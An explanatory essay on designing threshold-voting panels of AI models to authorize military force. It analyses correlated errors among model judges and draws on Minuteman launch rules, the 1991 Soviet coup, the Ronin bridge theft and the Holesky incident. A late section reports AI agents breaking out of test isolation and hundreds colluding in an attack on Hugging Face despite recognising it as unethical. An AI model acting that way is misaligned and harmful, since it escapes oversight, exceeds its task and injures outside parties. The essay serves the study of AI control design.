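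Later studies found the same pattern with other judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses panels of models to check product descriptions for online shops, tested 21 combinations of model and instructions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had ten open models judge which of two responses is better.

| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
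| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | about 0.2 | 3.5 |

In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Changing developers therefore helped more than changing the instructions, but most of the correlation remained. The panel outperformed each of its members, unlike Kohli's, so correlated judges can still be worth combining. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, the style of instructions or the random training seed did not eliminate shared errors. Two judges that differed only in that seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

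Tasks closer to judging an order seem to produce even higher correlations, but not all of the correlation comes from shared mistakes in reasoning. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Part of this comes from the events being forecast. If three sensible forecasters each give an event a 10% chance and it happens, all three have the same large error, though none of them reasoned badly. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of around 0.65 when models rated job applicants, but they measured errors against human ratings, so any quirk in a human rating appeared as an error shared by every model.

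### Looking for models that fail differently

Models from different companies may still make the same mistakes, so a designer needs another way to choose them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to find a way that needs no access to a model's internal workings. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much one model's text helped a compression program shorten another's. Text from two models compresses well together when the models build their sentences in similar ways. They used scrambled copies of the answers to correct for how often each character appears.

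They then compared this measure with the models' shared wrong answers on ten benchmarks. Shared error, scored so that zero means no more than chance, fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. When the researchers compared the meaning of the answers instead, the corresponding scores were almost the same, at 0.141 and 0.139. After they allowed for ability and similarity of meaning, the compression measure was related to shared failure on all ten benchmarks, but only modestly, with an average correlation of −0.22.

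Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would produce. Tieman and Markou studied only pairs and left open whether choosing dissimilar models makes a larger group more reliable. A designer could use their method to shortlist candidates and then test the full panel.

### What shared error does to e

These findings affect the choice of e, the largest number of uncaptured models that a design expects to endorse the same illegitimate order. Take the earlier example of seven models, one of them captured, where each of the other six mistakenly endorses 5% of illegitimate orders. To see the effect of correlation, suppose some orders are more deceptive than others, so the chance of error varies from order to order. The beta-binomial distribution is a standard way to model this. The table shows the smallest safe value of e for different limits on how often the designer will accept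 more than e mistaken endorsements.

| Accepted chance of more than e mistakes | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.2 | Correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1% | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 5 | 6 |

With one captured model, the threshold must be at least e + 2. It can't be higher than six, because the captured model may refuse a legitimate order, so a workable threshold exists only if e is four or less. If errors are independent, the panel can meet even the strictest standard in the table with k = 5. With a correlation of 0.2, it can meet the 1% standard only with k = 6, which lets a single mistaken refusal block a legitimate order. With a correlation of 0.4, it can't meet the 1% standard at all.

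The difference is small at 5% and large at 0.1%, so a designer who tests only for common mistakes could easily miss it. Under a five-of-seven rule, the share of illegitimate orders that result in wrongful force would rise from 0.009% with independent errors to 2.6% with a correlation of 0.4. Raising the threshold from four to five endorsements would also help less, removing only about 42% of wrongful force at that correlation, compared with 96% when errors are independent.

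A larger panel doesn't solve the problem. In the same model, even an unlimited number of honest voters with a two-thirds threshold would endorse about 1.4% of illegitimate orders, because those orders deceive most voters at once.

The effective number of votes can't replace this calculation, because a panel worth two independent votes doesn't behave like a panel of two, and a five-of-seven threshold has no meaning for 2.1 voters. The table also depends on the beta-binomial assumption, since correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models err together.

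### Why multiple-choice results cannot supply the number

Most of the published studies measure something other than e. Kim and colleagues' figures of 42% and 60% describe how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a yes-or-no vote there is only one wrong answer, so the figure would always be 100%. The panel's designer needs to know how often the models are wrong about the same order, which a leaderboard of exam questions can't measure.

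The direction of the mistakes also matters, because an exam score counts all mistakes alike, whereas e counts only wrongful endorsements. Seven cautious models might share many errors that are nearly all refusals, which would make e small and u, the number of missing endorsements, large. A shared tendency to accept official-looking documents would have the opposite effect.

Part of the measured overlap comes from the format of the test. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models. Apart from differences in overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which stayed with the letters when Ali rotated the options. Without one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, only a slight pattern remained. This kind of shared error would disappear in a decision to deploy drones, because the models would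 not be choosing among lettered options.

A preference for certain letters can't explain all the shared errors, though. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions, allowing for each model's favourite letters. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and gave the same wrong answer on 10 of them (71%), compared with the 38% expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Claude models, gave the same wrong answer on 6 of the 12 questions they both got wrong, but 12 questions were too few to rule out chance. All four models were wrong on six questions, though Ding notes that some of the official answers may be mistaken.

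Ding also shows why asking one model repeatedly is no substitute for asking several. Students in a university course put each question to GPT-4.1 fifty times. When at least 80% of its replies agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. If a vendor reported that its model had endorsed an order in 49 of 50 trials, the gate should count that as one endorsement.

Benchmark questions also don't come from a faction that has searched for the most persuasive forgery. Such a forgery could fool all the models, even if their errors rarely overlap on ordinary questions. But models with good evidence from several sources might make fewer shared mistakes about real orders than about ambiguous sentences.

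Kohli's data show how much the choice of test matters. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the sentence pairs. If a designer accepted a 5% chance of exceeding e and treated those pairs as orders, e would have to be nine, the size of the whole panel, and no threshold would work. This would be far too pessimistic if the models recognise a staged attack more easily than a subtle contradiction, which can only be established by testing the panel itself on illegitimate orders.

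## What deployed voting systems show

Systems already in use provide evidence of how people treat a threshold once it protects something valuable. Tests on staged orders can't show this, though they can measure how well models judge. Nuclear forces have long required several officers to act together, and blockchains protect large sums by counting digital signatures. None of these systems has AI models voting on whether an order is lawful, so each is relevant to only part of the panel's problem.

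### Launch votes in a Minuteman squadron

The Minuteman III is a nuclear missile that the US Air Force keeps in underground silos. A squadron has 50 missiles and five launch control centres, each with a crew of two officers. According to Twentieth Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*, a crew turns its keys to send a launch vote to any number of the squadron's missiles, and two different votes enable a launch. The threshold is therefore two of the squadron's five crews.

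Each centre also has its own two-out-of-two rule, because both officers must act at the same moment. According to the National Park Service, the switches at Delta One, a launch control centre in South Dakota, were 12 feet apart so that nobody could turn both keys alone. A faction would therefore need four officers, two in each of two centres, to supply the votes for a launch. It would also need the right codes, because crews must enable a missile before they can launch it.

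A launch normally takes two votes. The second can come from another centre or from an airborne command post, and the design includes a single-vote capability as a backup. The low threshold suits a force that expects to be attacked, because if an enemy destroyed three of the five centres, the other two could still launch.

By the earlier formula, stopping a launch by refusing to vote would take four centres. But a crew can also send an *inhibit* command, which tells the missiles not to launch. In the Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*, Wiese says that several centres can override one that tries to inhibit an authorized launch. Blocking a launch therefore takes at least two centres and at most four. Wiese doesn't explain how inhibits and votes combine, so the exact number is uncertain.

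If the ground centres fail, an aircraft can take over. According to *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (University of Arkansas Press, 2016), an appendix to a technical history of the missile, the airborne crew can launch or inhibit missiles only when the ground crews allow it or when the missile sites lose contact with them. This backup protects against a faction that wants to block a launch. On the AI panel, a similar backup would create a new way to force a launch, because a faction that controlled it could cut the links to the models and take their authority. The backup would therefore need a threshold as strict as the panel's.

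Every day, the crews also send the real inhibit code to all the missiles to confirm that it works, but they test the enabling mechanism with a dummy code that cannot arm the missile. If the enabling test fails, the guidance system shuts down. A panel could do the same by regularly halting real drones while testing launch orders only in simulation.

A Minuteman crew checks that a launch message is complete and that its codes match those in a sealed container but, unlike the panel, doesn't judge whether the order is wise or lawful. According to the University of Arkansas Press appendix, crews had to respond automatically, and an old saying among them held that a valid message counts even if the cook delivers it with lunch. The two-of-five rule protects against rogue crews, but whoever controls the codes can get votes from all five centres with a single illegitimate order.

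No one has ever launched a Minuteman without authorization. The voting rule alone doesn't explain this record, because the Air Force also screens its crews, seals the equipment and has each officer put a separate lock on the box that holds the keys and codes. The Air Force built Minuteman to respond at once and still required two crews to agree, which counters the objection that no military would accept a panel's vote on weapons it might need immediately.

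### Three briefcases in August 1991

On 18 August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday residence in Crimea and tried to take over the government. The coup collapsed within three days. It is the closest historical case to the panel's problem because the plotters included people with a formal role in controlling nuclear weapons.

*Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates evidence that the plotters' prosecutors collected. The Soviet command system had three portable briefcase terminals, held by Gorbachev, Defence Minister Dmitry Yazov, and Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the General Staff. The Moscow Times gives the same three names, citing one of the prosecutors.

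Yazov was one of the plotters, so they had his briefcase. Sources disagree on whether they also had Moiseyev's. Tsypkin describes him as a supporter of the coup, but the Los Angeles Times (1991) printed a correction saying that nobody had established this. Gorbachev denied that Moiseyev had supported the coup when he made him defence minister after it. The plotters therefore controlled one working briefcase and possibly a second.

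The plotters disabled Gorbachev's briefcase without his cooperation or that of the officers who operated it. At 16:32 on 18 August, the officers' communications went dead. A general involved in the plot told the officer on duty that this was intentional and would last 24 hours. Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who ran the responsible division in Moscow, heard the next morning that a rock slide had damaged the cable. When the General Staff wanted to recall the officers, it had to get the KGB, the Soviet security service, to restore a telephone line. The officers flew to Moscow that evening with the briefcase, which no longer worked because its memory had been erased.

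Boldyrev testified that disconnecting the president's terminal disabled the whole command system. If he was right, the plotters could not use the two remaining briefcases to launch missiles. Tsypkin adds that operators in Moscow then deactivated those briefcases as well. He also cites well-informed sources who believed that the heads of the rocket forces, navy and air force had agreed to stop the plotters from issuing nuclear orders.

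Yuri Maslyukov, a senior official who oversaw the defence industry, said, however, that the General Staff could launch a retaliatory strike without the president. Both his account and Boldyrev's testimony may be true, because the briefcases were only one form of control, used to authorize a strike, and the General Staff may have had other means of ordering one. Holding one or two briefcases probably did not give the plotters the power to launch, but it is less clear what the General Staff could have done on their behalf. Experts also disagreed at the time. Senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about the matter in Moscow on 2 September and was not reassured, according to the National Security Archive (2021).

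The public evidence doesn't show how many terminals had to agree, and the existence of three briefcases doesn't establish a two-out-of-three rule, so nobody can calculate how many the plotters needed to force a launch. According to Boldyrev, disconnecting one terminal was enough to block a launch, as it would be on a panel that required unanimity. The plotters did this through the KGB's control of the telephone lines, just as a faction might ground the drones by cutting a data link.

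They also had a possible way to replace Gorbachev's briefcase. Under Soviet succession rules, the military was to activate a backup briefcase for Vice President Gennady Yanaev if the president died or lost office. The plotters announced that Gorbachev was ill and that Yanaev had taken over. Tsypkin found no evidence that Yanaev received a briefcase. He suggests that the generals were reluctant to give one to a man who was visibly shaking and drunk, and who was leading a coup that might fail.

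If so, the generals' hesitation about who would win was the safeguard that mattered, and it was not part of any voting rule. A gate that automatically accepted a new official's key as soon as someone registered it would have lacked that safeguard. This supports protecting changes to the panel's membership as strongly as the use of force, especially during a disputed succession.

The reforms after the coup mostly left the nuclear command system unchanged. President Boris Yeltsin broke up the KGB, separating government communications and the president's bodyguards from its other functions. In the panel's terms, he split up a capture unit but kept the same threshold. The episode doesn't show how well the system would have worked against a determined attempt to launch, since there is no evidence that the plotters wanted one.

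### Five signatures at Ronin

Ronin is a blockchain that the company Sky Mavis developed for its online game, Axie Infinity. A "bridge" let players move cryptocurrency between Ronin and Ethereum, a much larger blockchain. Each withdrawal from the bridge needed approval from any five of its nine *validators*, computers that check and sign transactions. By the simple formulas, an attacker needed five validators' signing keys to force a withdrawal and had to disable five validators to block one.

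On 23 March 2022, attackers obtained five signatures and withdrew 173,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, and 25.5 million USDC, a currency tied to the dollar. Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022) traces the theft to one employee the attackers had deceived. They used that employee's access to enter Sky Mavis's systems, where they gained control of the company's four validators.

The fifth signature came from a validator run by the Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's users and investors. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy demand, the Axie DAO let it sign certain transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. Three months later, the attackers used it to get the last signature they needed.

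The table counts successful acts of subversion instead of keys. It assumes that taking over Sky Mavis was one act and that, without the permission, each of the other five validators would have required a separate one. The permission let Sky Mavis add the Axie DAO's signature but not withhold it, so the two became a single capture unit for forcing an action but remained separate for blocking one.

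| Rule | Permission to sign for the Axie DAO | Acts to force a payment | Acts to block one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | Still active | 1 | 2 |
| 5 of 9 | Withdrawn | 2 | 2 |
| 8 of 9 | Still active | 4 | 1 |
| 8 of 9 | Withdrawn | 5 | 1 |

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis chose a threshold of five because some validators had fallen behind. A higher threshold might have left customers unable to withdraw their money. After the theft, Ronin raised the threshold to eight, which would have stopped attackers with only five keys. But two stalled validators could then halt all payments, and Sky Mavis could block payments on its own.

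In Ronin's announcement, the company blamed the small number of validators and planned to expand from nine to 21 within three months and eventually to more than 100. But if the validators had been doubled to 18 in the same proportions, with eight at Sky Mavis and two at the Axie DAO, a ten-vote threshold would still have failed in the same way. Withdrawing the old permission would have given more protection than doubling the validators.

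The signatures on the fraudulent withdrawals were valid, so checking them could not show that someone other than the validators was using the keys. Investigators later used the signatures to identify which validators' keys the attackers had used. Ronin noticed the theft six days later, when a customer reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. It had no proper system for monitoring large withdrawals, and it said its new bridge would require a person to be involved in them.

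Ronin's reports are first-hand, though Sky Mavis had an interest in how customers understood its mistakes. They show that one compromised employee and one forgotten permission could defeat a five-of-nine rule. Sky Mavis could repair the loss by raising $150 million and using its own funds to reimburse customers, but a government has no comparable remedy once its drones have seized a parliament.

### Ethereum's one-third and two-thirds limits

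Ronin's attackers needed keys. On an Ethereum test network called Holesky, most of the voters supported an invalid result without any attack at all.

Ethereum's validators deposit ether as a *stake*, and each validator's vote counts in proportion to its stake. They vote on *checkpoints*, which mark the state of the blockchain at regular intervals. A checkpoint is *justified* when validators with at least two thirds of the stake vote for it. It normally becomes *finalized*, meaning the network treats it as permanent, once the next checkpoint built on it is justified too.

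These limits follow from the same overlap as the rule for Byzantine agreement. Two groups that each hold two thirds of the stake must share at least

2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3

of the total. Two contradictory checkpoints can therefore both be finalized only if validators with at least a third of the stake break the voting rules. Ethereum can identify them by their signatures and confiscate part of their deposits, a penalty called *slashing*. Validators with more than a third can also prevent finalization by not voting, because the others then can't reach two thirds. Forcing a checkpoint through without honest support takes two thirds.

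As in any Byzantine agreement, the overlap prevents contradictory decisions but not mistaken ones.

### A shared setting at Holesky

Ethereum validators run two programs. An *execution client* checks transactions, and a *consensus client* exchanges votes with the rest of the network. Different teams write competing versions of each, partly so that a bug in one will not affect every validator.

Developers activated the Pectra upgrade on Holesky on 24 February 2025. Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* reports that three of the five teams that write execution clients had not set the correct address for validator deposits. This address is different on each Ethereum network. The three teams' clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, accepted an invalid block, while Erigon and Reth worked correctly (EthStaker, 2025).

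Sigma Prime's *The Pectra Holesky Incident* says that a supermajority of the network voted for the bad block, which became part of a justified checkpoint. It was never finalized, according to EtherWorld's *Holesky Testnet Incident Postmortem Report*. The error still passed the two-thirds threshold without any captured validators.

The five separately written programs would have given more protection if validators had used them equally. With a fifth of the stake on each, the three faulty programs would have had 60% of the vote, too little to justify the wrong checkpoint. The network would still have stalled, because the two correct programs would have had only 40%.

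Diversity in one part of the system also did not make up for a lack of it in another. ChainSafe develops Lodestar, one of the competing consensus clients. According to its *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective*, all of ChainSafe's own Holesky validators used Geth to check transactions, so they followed the majority onto the invalid chain. Seven AI models from seven developers could fail the same way if they all relied on one program to check an official's credentials or to convert the order into a standard form.

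Some machines repeated the mistake because they relied on earlier votes. Lighthouse, Sigma Prime's consensus client, didn't check transactions while catching up with the network. It followed the chain with the most votes, and once it saw a justified checkpoint, it ignored every chain that did not include it. New machines therefore got stuck on the wrong chain, and Sigma Prime had to add a way for their operators to reject the bad block by hand. The panel may need a similar procedure, because a drone that treats any valid vote as proof of legitimacy cannot recover from a mistaken one.

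Validators keep a record of what they have signed so that they don't accidentally vote for two conflicting checkpoints and lose part of their stake. On Holesky, this protection stopped many validators that had voted for the invalid chain from supporting the correct one. EthStaker at first told operators not to disable the protection, because slashings were making the network less stable. By 28 February, it was telling them to disable it so that the network could recover.

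The developers planned to slash validators in controlled batches and expected to wait several weeks before the network could finalize checkpoints again, according to their *Holesky Incident Debrief Notes*. *Majority Fork Protection Through Distributed Validator Technology* points out that validators in an honest minority also incur penalties when the majority follows the wrong chain.

The AI panel's signing chips could likewise stop models from correcting an honest mistake, which is another reason to let a halt override an earlier order. Having operators switch off the chips' protection during a crisis would be dangerous, because a faction could invent a crisis to make them do it.

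The Holesky incident confirms that a common-mode event can affect more than two thirds of the voters even when separate teams wrote the programs they use. It doesn't show how likely such a failure is where money or weapons are at stake. Holesky is a test network whose ether has no real value, and the share of validators using each program may have differed from that on the main network.

### Hundreds of agents from one developer

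The models on a panel might also misbehave together without forming a faction or making an honest mistake. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through a cybersecurity test that was supposed to keep them isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of another, GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it.

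The two figures, about 58% (700 of 1,200) and 90%, are both far above one third. Neither covers all the agents in the test, most of which never joined the discussion. But if a panel's members were copies of one model and were exposed to the same influence, the number that misbehaved could easily exceed what a Byzantine protocol can withstand.

The agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, so they did not make an honest error. They also had not been captured, at least in the sense of someone else controlling their votes. A designer would still have to count such models in f, as Byzantine faults.

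The agents were not voting, and they influenced one another through messages. The incident therefore can't show how often separate copies would independently choose the same misconduct, or whether models from other developers would have joined them. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the huge volume of records, and they could not rule out that the model had misled them.

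### Selection and missing base rates

Voting systems usually attract public attention when they fail. Ronin published its account because customers had lost money, and Holesky's developers wrote theirs because the network had broken down. If the Ronin attackers had obtained only four keys, there might have been no public report. Counting the failures in such reports would therefore overestimate how often thresholds fail.

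Secrecy can bias the record in the opposite direction. Governments have reasons to conceal a near miss with nuclear weapons, and a faction that succeeded might suppress the evidence. Much of what is known about the Soviet briefcases comes from prosecutors, who could question the plotters and witnesses because the coup had failed.

To estimate how often a threshold fails, a researcher would need to know how many similar systems existed, how long they operated and how many people tried to subvert them. None of these cases provides those figures. If each year were an independent trial, even 60 years without an unauthorized launch would rule out only an annual risk above about 5%, with 95% confidence. The true risk may be far lower, but the absence of launches alone can't establish that. If nobody seriously tried to subvert the system, the record is even weaker evidence of how well it would resist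 an attempt.

There is also no public case of a panel of AI models from several vendors authorizing force. Voters in the deployed systems decide easier questions. A Minuteman crew compares codes, and an Ethereum validator applies rules that developers can check afterwards, as they did when they found that the Holesky block was invalid. The panel would have no such test for whether an attack on parliament was real.
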